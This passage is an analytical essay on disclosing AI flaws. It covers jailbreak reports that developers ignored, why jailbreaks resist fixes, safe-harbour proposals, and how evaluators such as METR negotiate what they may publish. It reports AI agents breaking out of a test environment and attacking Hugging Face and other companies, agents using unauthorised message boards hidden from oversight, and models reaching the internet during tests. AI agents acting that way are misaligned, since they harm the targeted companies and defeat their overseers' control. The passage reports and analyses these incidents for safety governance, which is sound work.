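Researchers who report jailbreaks say they get even less response. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark LLMs* that many leading models were still open to a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. They developed a more general version, which got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tested, and reported it to several leading developers through official channels. Several never replied. Others said jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, and suggested other places to send the report.

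*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023) describes a different jailbreak, reported to OpenAI and Google in December 2023 and to DeepSeek in June 2025. None of the three formally acknowledged the report, and the method worked on models released from 2023 to 2025. For *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers wrote to Anthropic's safety address in April 2026 and again in May, and got no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses found on published papers. One answered and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams. They also sent OpenAI a report through its online form.

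All of this comes from the researchers' side. A developer may use a report to retrain a model or adjust a filter without telling the person who sent it, and people who got a helpful reply have less reason to complain about the process. Some developers also pay for such findings. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, mention a bounty programme for AI flaws that HackerOne supported with Anthropic. But the method from Reddit still worked seven months after it was posted, although some of the developers may never have noticed the post.

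### Why a jailbreak is hard to close

Patched headphones can check whether a device is on a list of paired ones, but a model has no comparable list of harmful requests. It learns from examples which requests to refuse, and people can ask for the same thing in an enormous number of ways.

A developer who receives a report of a jailbreak can seldom fix it completely. The developer can train the model to refuse similar requests and add a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model and what comes out. These measures may stop the reported wording and many close variants, but a new wording may be different enough to get through. If the developer makes the filter much stricter, it will start to block legitimate questions from chemists and security staff.

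It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. A model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence of a fix. When Mindgard retested Cline, the agent recognised most of the planted instructions and ignored them all, but Mindgard warned that variations might still succeed.

One method often works on several developers' models. Developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the models are likely to have similar gaps. As with the headphone brands, publishing a method that works on one model may expose the others. But Airoha could write a single correction for all the brands, whereas each AI developer has to retrain its own model or adjust its own filters.

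A developer cannot fix every copy of a model it has released for anyone to download, because people keep copies on their own machines and can decline updates. Fire and colleagues consider such releases irreversible for this reason.

Jailbreaks meet only some of the conditions for a threat to publish to work. Publication may do a developer little harm, because jailbreaks are so common. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 members in 2025, so another method isn't newsworthy unless it produces something shocking. The developer can fix a jailbreak only partially, so publication may still do harm after the developer has done its best. The threat is credible, since academic researchers normally publish their findings. But if the paper will appear whatever the developer does, a quick repair helps the developer only to the extent that it holds.

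### Legal risk and a proposal for reporting

A finder also has to be free to look for the flaw and publish it, and for jailbreaks this freedom is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The companies' terms of service forbade much of this research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. A researcher who broke the terms could lose the account needed for the research, or even face legal action. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. A speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* said some researchers also fear hurting their chances of getting a job at these companies.

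People who study ordinary security flaws have somewhat better protection in the United States. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department said four years earlier that it would no longer seek charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. That policy fits a flaw like Cursor's well, but it less clearly covers someone who gets a chatbot to give instructions for a crime, because no one has broken into anything. Cohen and Sherrets report that HackerOne has asked the department to extend its protection to AI research and has supported an exemption from copyright law.

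In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors including Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel, set out a fuller proposal. It explains that many researchers either do not report flaws or tell one developer and leave out others whose models have the same flaw, and it proposes three changes.

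Finders would fill in a standard AI flaw report with the system's name, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, and the developer's policies that it violates. If the flaw is in the model's answers, they should also report how often the bad answers appear. That frequency is useful for jailbreaks because a developer can then measure whether a change has made them rarer instead of arguing over a single example.

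The group thinks developers should set up disclosure programmes that offer more than an email address, so that finders can report anonymously and follow what happens to the report. The programmes should accept safety flaws as well as security holes, which would end the "out of scope" replies that Fire and colleagues received. They should also publish rules for testers, and developers should promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester broke those rules.

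A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, such as developers of similar models, services that host them and companies that build products on them, and would tell the public later. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and help handle requests for more time. This is close to what CERT has done since it adopted its deadline in 2000. The centre would solve the problem of whom to notify, but it would do less about the lack of a complete fix. Publishing a jailbreak on a set date can push developers to make it work in fewer cases sooner, but some people who use the published method may still find a version that works.

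In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of protections that any company can adopt for people who test its AI systems. It builds on a similar 2022 text for ordinary security research, which many companies have adopted. There seems to be no public list of AI developers that have adopted the new one, so it is hard to say how much researchers' protection has changed since the review of the seven companies.

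A safe harbour may not protect every finder who makes a threat. HackerOne's published terms for ordinary security research exclude work done "for the purpose of extortion", which would rule out a finder who demands payment for silence. A finder who asks only for a repair and sets a reasonable deadline should be protected, since the terms refer disputes about good faith to common practice in security research, where such deadlines are normal. Safe harbours are also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes being pressed can decline to offer one.

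## Why the threat fails for a dangerous capability

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer hears the evaluator out and decides to release the model anyway. A finder on Bugtraq would have named a date and threatened to publish, but there is a short argument that an evaluator cannot do this:

1. Publishing the finding would spread the hazard, because people who want to misuse the model would learn from it.
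2. The public could not use the finding to protect itself.
3. The developer has no fix to offer, so publication could not bring one sooner.
4. A responsible evaluator would therefore not publish, and since the developer knows this, the threat carries no weight.

If the first three claims are true, the evaluator is like the finder in the no-patch example above, whose publishing could only add to users' losses, and the fourth claim follows. But the first three are much truer of some parts of a finding than of others. Much of the argument's force comes from treating a finding as something an evaluator must either publish whole or keep secret.

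### What a finding contains

Shevlane and colleagues list four kinds of evaluation material that may be hazardous: results, test datasets, elicitation techniques, and models that researchers have trained to have a dangerous capability. They compare the most ambitious work on such models to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous. No responsible evaluator would threaten to release these models, so this section does not discuss them further. The "results" category is too broad, because it includes the bare fact that the capability exists, a measure of its strength, and transcripts of the model's output.

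The table applies the five layers to an invented case. The evaluator has tested an unreleased model on a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. It has also questioned the model directly about dangerous subjects.

| Layer | What the evaluator has | Use to an attacker | Embarrassment to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model crossed the evaluator's threshold for help with biological weapons | Usually slight | Possibly large |
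| Strength | 18 of 40 novices finished the task with the model, and 6 of 40 with internet search alone | Slight as a total, more if broken down by step | Possibly large |
| Elicitation method | Prompts, tools and extra training that took specialists three weeks to devise | Large | Usually small |
| Test data | 300 questions with experts' answers and marking rules | Moderate | Little or none |
| Transcripts | The model's best answers, some of them on dangerous subjects | Large | Large |

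An attacker who reads that the model crossed the threshold learns which model to try. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that one could be built. They worry that published results could likewise prompt spending on new weapons programmes. That would be a good reason for silence if a model had devised a kind of weapon nobody had thought of. The reason is weaker in the invented case, since anyone planning such an attack in 2026 has probably already thought of asking an AI model for help.

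Publishing the capability's overall strength is also fairly safe, but publishing a breakdown by step is riskier. If novices nearly always failed at one stage without the model and passed it with the model's help, an attacker would know what to ask about. AI may also have made such hints more useful. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, warned in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's effect on software security, reports demonstrations in which models did this within hours. It also found that attacks in general have not come noticeably sooner after disclosure, so the danger may not have spread far yet.

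Without the specialists' method, the model in the invented case does little better than its predecessor. Publishing the method would save an attacker three weeks of work that they might not have been able to do themselves, and the method might also work on similar models. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. Few newspaper readers would care which prompts the evaluator used, so publishing them would add little to the developer's embarrassment. The exception is a very simple method, such as asking plain questions. If those drew the model's most dangerous answers, the developer would look terrible, but the evaluator could hardly say so without revealing the method.

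The test questions show which points an expert thinks are important, and someone could use the answers to train another model. Publishing them would also make the test unreliable, because a developer could train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model would then pass without being any safer. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this on purpose to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

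The transcripts are the only layer that is both very useful to an attacker and very embarrassing to the developer. They are also the hardest to take back, because a reader can follow the instructions without access to the model.

An evaluator could therefore threaten to publish the existence and rough strength of the capability and keep the other layers secret. This is harder with software, where the pressure usually comes from details that put the vendor's customers at risk. But the evaluator would lose some credibility, because people would have to take its word that a model crossed a threshold, whereas anyone with the right equipment can run an exploit and see that it works.

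Readers may also be unable to tell how much of the result is due to the model. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models each received the files containing six of the software flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Mythos Preview may have been far more capable, or Anthropic may have used better tools or searched for longer. The study concludes that the public evidence does not yet separate these explanations. A developer could make the same point to dismiss an evaluator's bare statement.

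### What developers announce themselves

Developers publish the fact that a model has a dangerous capability, so they evidently do not think that fact alone is too dangerous to disclose. In June 2026 Anthropic issued a system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

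Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

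OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In these announcements, the developers disclosed that a capability existed and roughly how strong it was, but not how an attacker could get the help. The announcements are therefore good evidence that an evaluator could disclose as much without doing serious harm. The comparison is imperfect because the developers already had safeguards in place or were preparing them. An evaluator in dispute with a developer might be announcing that a dangerous model is on sale without effective safeguards, and an attacker would then know to hurry. That risk is much smaller before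 release, when attackers normally can't reach the model.

Publishing the fact that a model has a dangerous capability can also do harm without helping attackers. Dangerous capabilities tend to rise with a model's general ability, so Shevlane and colleagues worry that rival developers who see such a result may realise they are behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. They suggest that developers tell one another only when a model passes certain thresholds, set high enough to reveal little, and wait until release to share more. An evaluator could follow the same rule when reporting to the public.

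The announcement might not hurt the developer at all. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, that alarming results about what a model can do "play well for developers". A finding that a model could help with a cyberattack also suggests that it is very good at programming. Leicht adds that developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards.

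The way OpenAI released the news about Astra fits this view but does not prove it. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It told Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and giving one outlet an early story is a common way to get attention. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains the announcement differently, saying the company owed the public and security specialists transparency about a possible shift in capabilities. OpenAI may have had both motives.

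These announcements also committed the companies to things that customers dislike, which counts against Leicht's view. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's model, sent users to an older model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. He still thought it was very obviously the best model available. This is only one review, but it suggests that a developer can admit to a dangerous capability, annoy its customers with safeguards and still keep them. There seems to be no study like Telang and Wattal's on software flaws that examines how news of a dangerous capability affects a developer's value or sales.

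An announcement is more likely to hurt the developer if it is about the developer's conduct. Saying that a model is good enough at biology to be dangerous is partly praise. It is much worse for the developer if an evaluator says that the model crossed CB-2 although the developer had said it did not, or that the developer knew of the danger and went ahead without safeguards. The evaluator could say either without revealing its method.

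Even such accusations may lose their effect if they become routine. Leicht thinks each alarming result without consequences makes the next one easier to ignore, and that if nothing bad follows, critics will say the evaluators raised a false alarm. He wrote that evaluation results had no tangible effect on whether developers released their models. That is no longer true in general, since OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after seeing the results. But those results came from OpenAI's own tests, and an outside evaluator's announcement might not have had the same effect.

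### Would attackers find the method anyway?

Publishing an elicitation method may add little danger if attackers will soon discover it themselves. Supporters of full disclosure have long made this argument about software flaws, and researchers have tried to measure how often two people find the same flaw.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted that it happened often enough to justify reporting flaws at all. He imagined someone who is the first to find a flaw. If they report it, the vendor releases a patch and attackers learn of the flaw at the same time. Users who are slow to install the patch then suffer losses of C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, which has probability p. In that case, users lose C_priv while a few attackers use it in secret, and then C_pub once it becomes known. Reporting the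 flaw therefore reduces expected losses only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones, p has to be more than 50 per cent. If they do a tenth as much, p has to be more than about 91 per cent.

Rescorla thought p was probably far lower. He looked in a government database for signs that flaws in a program became rarer as people found them. If the supply were running out, two people would often find the same flaw. He found very little sign that the supply was running out, and could not rule out one so large that p was close to zero. Even on his most generous reading of the data, half the flaws in a program would be undiscovered after two and a half years. Losses that far in the future count for less than losses today, so he found little reason to report flaws even then.

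Christopher Cramer (2004) of Duke University objected to the assumption on Bugtraq within days of the paper's announcement. A critic on another mailing list said that in his experience people tended to find the same flaws, and Rescorla agreed that how often this happened was an open question.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment examined the 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004. He contacted finders or read their own notices to check whether they had worked independently. At least 14 of the flaws, or 7.7 per cent, had two or three independent finders before Microsoft released its patch. The true rate was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone and attackers do not report the flaws they find. Ozment suggested that finders discover the same flaws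 because they use similar tools, concentrate on the same sensitive parts of a program, and all start looking for a new type of flaw once somebody discovers it.

Ozment's figures show that p is not close to zero, but not that it is high enough to satisfy Rescorla's inequality. Microsoft usually took less than three months to make a patch. If 7.7 per cent of flaws had a second finder in every three months, about 80 per cent would have one within five years. Lbath and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of 5.7 per cent a year, based on flaws that their finders had kept private. At that rate, about 25 per cent would have a second finder within five years. If secret attacks did as much damage as public ones, reporting would reduce losses at the higher rate and increase them at the lower.

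AI has probably raised the rediscovery rate for software. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the agreed publication date. Bagnall estimated that maybe a third of the valid security flaws in Samba reached its developers more than once. But some flaws are much easier to rediscover than others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave less advanced models the files containing flaws that AI systems had already found. With some added context, every model found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws in four searches than in one. A determined attacker can therefore rediscover many flaws by repeating the search, but some still seem to need a better model.

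Elicitation methods probably differ just as widely. Thousands of users might find a simple change of wording within days of a model's release. The method in the invented case took specialists three weeks, and few people who want to make a weapon have the necessary skill in both biology and AI models. The method also included extra training. A developer that hosts its model on its own computers can refuse to offer this training to ordinary customers, and as long as it does, an attacker cannot use that part of the method, whether or not the evaluator publishes it.

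That protection may not last, because another developer can release a downloadable model with the same capability. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, came out four months after Mythos Preview became available to partners. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit for flaws in web browsers in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. Lbath and colleagues found that downloadable models matched the scores of restricted ones on 12 security benchmarks after about eight months. A method that an evaluator kept secret in April might therefore work by December on a model that nobody can withdraw. These figures are for hacking, though, and progress in biology may be slower or faster.

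The chance that attackers will rediscover the method doesn't justify publishing it. Publishing a software flaw can lead to a patch, and the damage falls as users install it. If a capability has no complete fix, the damage from publication may continue for years, so C_pub is very large compared with C_priv and p has to be close to 1. Even if attackers were certain to find the method in eight months, the delay would be worthwhile. Rediscovery is a better reason for disclosing early that the capability exists, because this gives other people time to prepare.

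### Who can act on a warning

Most people can do little with the finding to protect themselves from a biological weapon, but some of the organisations that protect them can use it. Companies that make DNA to order could check customers and orders more strictly. Hospitals could review how they would recognise and treat an unusual disease, and public health laboratories could watch for one.

These organisations need different amounts of detail. A hospital may only need to know that an attack has become more likely. A company making DNA needs to know what kind of order to look out for, and that detail would also help an attacker. In the invented case, the evaluator could tell the few companies concerned in confidence. That might protect people well, but it would put no pressure on the developer, because its customers would never hear about it. A public warning has a separate defensive purpose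 only when too many people need it for the evaluator to tell them all privately, as with network administrators.

Administrators can also do more with a warning than almost anyone else. If they learn that a model can find and exploit flaws on its own, they can install patches sooner and disconnect machines that don't need to be on the internet. Some of the model's results are ordinary vulnerabilities that a vendor can repair. An evaluator can report these privately and, if necessary, set deadlines in the usual way, whatever the developer does about the model.

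This can help only as quickly as maintainers fix flaws and organisations install the patches. By November 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had fixed only 464 of 1,871 flaws that Anthropic had reported after an outside firm reviewed them, and 165 of 3,216 that it had reported directly. The two sets of reports may have differed in quality and severity, so their fix rates are hard to compare, but most of the flaws in both were still open. Once a patch is available, large organisations can take more than six months to install it on 90 per cent of their machines. If downloadable models catch up within four to eight months, a warning at the time of release leaves little time to spare.

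### A remedy that costs more than a patch

A developer cannot patch knowledge of biology out of a model the way Airoha patched the missing pairing check. But a developer that hosts the model can restrict what users may ask, limit access to people it has vetted, delay the release or withdraw the model. In one respect, this is easier than patching headphones, because the developer can make the change for every user at once and nobody has to install anything.

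Developers have used all of these remedies. Anthropic sent Mythos 5 to selected partners and gave the public Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra until it had better safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked several companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The claim that a developer has no fix to offer is therefore too strong. But OpenAI was responding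 to its own tests and a real attack, and an evaluator can't use either as a threat.

The remedies cost far more than a patch. Telang and Wattal cited estimates that would put a typical security fix in the tens of thousands of dollars, even after a product's release. A developer that delays its best model loses sales for as long as the delay lasts, while its competitors keep selling theirs. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to promise customers or investors a model by a particular date, which is sensible partly because such a promise makes it harder to stop.

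Restrictions are easier to impose but still unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to security. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

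An evaluator is more likely to succeed with a specific demand that costs the developer fairly little than with a demand to cancel the release. In the worked example above, a little embarrassment was enough to make the vendor patch sooner because doing so cost it so little. A developer will not withdraw its most profitable model to avoid one bad headline, but it might add a filter for certain biology questions or require proof that a customer works in a laboratory.

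These remedies are also incomplete. A filter can fail, as jailbreaks show, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even if the developer withdrew a hosted model, the method might still work on another developer's model, and the transcripts would be as dangerous as before. Project Zero can publish the details of a flaw after a patch, but an evaluator may have to keep its method and transcripts secret for years, whatever the developer does.

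### What an evaluator could credibly threaten

Project Zero used a fixed deadline to make its threats to publish believable, and it is willing to carry them out because it thinks a single published flaw seldom helps attackers much. An evaluator could set a deadline for publishing its method too, but if the method helped with biological weapons, the evaluator would have to do something terrible to prove it was serious. The more responsible a developer thought the evaluator was, the less it would believe the threat. Developers might believe a reckless evaluator, but few would give it access to their next model.

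The method might also become public against the evaluator's wishes, if staff leak it or a user finds something similar by chance and posts it online. A developer may well act out of fear of this, as a vendor might have patched for fear that RepSec's customers would talk. But the evaluator can't offer to remove the risk in return for compliance, so it gains little bargaining power.

The four-step argument therefore holds for the elicitation method, the most dangerous test data and the transcripts. Publishing them would help attackers, the people who need a warning can mostly do without them, and restricting or withdrawing the model would not make them safe to publish. The evaluator therefore has good reason not to publish them, and the developer can reasonably expect it to hold them back.

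The argument does not apply to disclosing that the capability exists or, in most cases, its rough strength. Developers publish this information themselves, some institutions can act on it, and the developer can respond by restricting or delaying the model. In the invented case, the evaluator could credibly threaten to announce on a set date that the model tripled novices' success at the stand-in task and is about to go on sale without adequate safeguards. If the developer adds the safeguards, the accusation is no longer true and the evaluator has no reason to make it. But the developer may ignore the threat if it expects customers to read the announcement mainly as proof of how good the model is.

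## What AI evaluators may publish, and how developers have responded

Someone who found a flaw in Unix in 1994 could describe it on Bugtraq without anyone's permission. But an evaluator who wants to test an AI model before its release needs access from the developer, which can set conditions, often in a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator in the invented case could threaten to announce its finding only if those conditions allowed it to do so. It would also have to consider whether the developer would invite it back.

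METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 in 2023, has worked under many such agreements and usually publishes their main terms. Its website lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so METR needed no agreement and could publish whatever it found. But because those models were already public, no finding could have delayed their release. Researchers who test a company's hosted models uninvited also face the legal risks that safe harbours are meant to reduce.

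### Who approves the report

In its earliest tests, METR had no power to threaten developers with publication. It later described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits, done under confidentiality agreements. It wrote that "we didn't have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the companies, and that nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a release decision. METR could not train GPT-4 further or test the final version, so even in private OpenAI could have answered a worrying result by pointing out that the finished model was different.

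By August 2025 METR was publishing detailed reports, but OpenAI had to approve them. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to show whether the test results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the results. That October METR published a review of OpenAI's safety tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI had released for anyone to download. METR wrote that a confidentiality agreement "required us to share this post with OpenAI for review and approval" and that the GPT-5 report had gone through a similar process. METR did not change its conclusions in either case.

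METR made one material cut to its gpt-oss review. It had urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as dangerous, and in describing OpenAI's response, it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. That is an ordinary reason, but the passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had only partly followed. METR could still tell readers that it had removed something, and roughly what.

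METR also lists its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, as a partnership with OpenAI. The terms were probably similar, since METR later said that its earlier arrangements had required it to submit "certain evaluation reports" for approval. Its work with Anthropic that autumn had limits too. Anthropic showed METR unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with the internal evidence behind an earlier safety ruling. Anthropic also answered an assurance checklist, but METR could not publish the answers, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment that they were good.

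Publication terms improved in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. But the agreements "did not give them the right to approve this industry-level publication". METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, only to notify them.

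The companies still had a good deal of control over what METR published. Each company could leave the project without METR telling anyone until it approved the release of its information, so a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn. Each could also redact or anonymise anything confidential, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

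METR also restrained itself. It says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and one reader commented beneath the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, as most careful authors would anyway. Its decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies matters more, because a company fears bad publicity most when customers can see that a competitor did better.

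Project Zero makes its threats believable by enforcing its deadlines, and it can keep doing so because it rarely needs a vendor's help to find a flaw. An AI evaluator that publishes something a developer wanted kept quiet may also make its later threats more believable, but it may lose the access it needs for another evaluation. A developer that knows the evaluator runs this risk will take its threats less seriously.

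Money is a smaller part of the problem for METR, which accepts no payment for this work. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It does accept free access and computing credits. It could probably afford to buy the credits, but it cannot buy access to a model that is not yet on sale.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR set out what a thorough independent investigation of such an incident would need. The next day, 29 July, it agreed to a much narrower one. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for what was meant to be two days. They reported their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The table compares the access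 METR had recommended, as summarised by The Decoder, with the access the investigators got.

| Recommended access | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No use of the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 285 selected transcripts at first, about 1,300 by the third visit |
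| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The investigators answered seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had added one of these, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were sound. They also left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

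These limits kept the report from assessing OpenAI's conduct, where an outside finding would probably have hurt the company most. The report describes the agents at length and states that about 700 of them joined the attack, but it could not address whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI "was able to redact any non-public information from this post", although they could always describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 passages of the models' raw reasoning. Their private report had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

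They were also unusually frank about a pressure that the right to publish does not remove. While drafting, they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. They say this affected their judgment about what to include and which redactions to accept, though they stand by their claims.

The investigators got more than OpenAI had first offered. In their first private report, they questioned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In the second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. This looks like a small case of leverage through publication, since a company that expects investigators to report that they were not shown everything has a reason to show them more. OpenAI may equally have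 wanted a better investigation for itself, because its staff were still working out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues thank OpenAI for being forthcoming.

### Verdicts without the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic also had incidents to explain, and METR was to hold an inquiry there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. This is a sensible precaution after such incidents, but it gives a developer another ground for refusing an evaluator access. As of 5 November, METR's list of publications showed no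 report from the inquiry.

METR's next review of Anthropic appeared on 20 October under older terms. Anthropic had published a Risk Report in August, in which it argued that the risks from its models were low. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer does not want. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic had "the right to veto publication of this review" and to redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, but if it had vetoed the review, readers would not have known.

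Two more reviews followed on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact confidential information from both, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages.

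The redactions left METR's main findings in place. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic also let METR publish a disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration. An evaluator in the invented case might threaten to make a similar accusation, but METR published this one with Anthropic's knowledge.

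Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions the same day. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his reply and notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Both of his reasons may be sincere, and Shevlane and colleagues had worried about the same effect on rivals three years earlier. But one redaction can protect both the public and Anthropic's lead, so a reader cannot tell how much each reason counted.

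METR itself complained that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, had made the general case for showing the evidence in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing for herself and not for METR. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that even a good score on a developer's alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. She argues that outsiders therefore need to see the evidence, because a verdict alone gives other researchers nothing to test or build on.

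Her argument also applies to threats, since a developer can easily dismiss an unsupported statement. The evaluator's right to announce a redaction offers some protection, because it gives the developer a reason not to hide evidence. In November, Anthropic evidently decided that a redaction was worth making anyway.

### A state evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute also needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, but it answers to the British government. In August and September 2026 it published accounts of models taking unauthorized actions during tests. Wijk and colleagues cite one of these, a report on an incident during cyber testing, in a note on other companies' agents improvising message boards to communicate.

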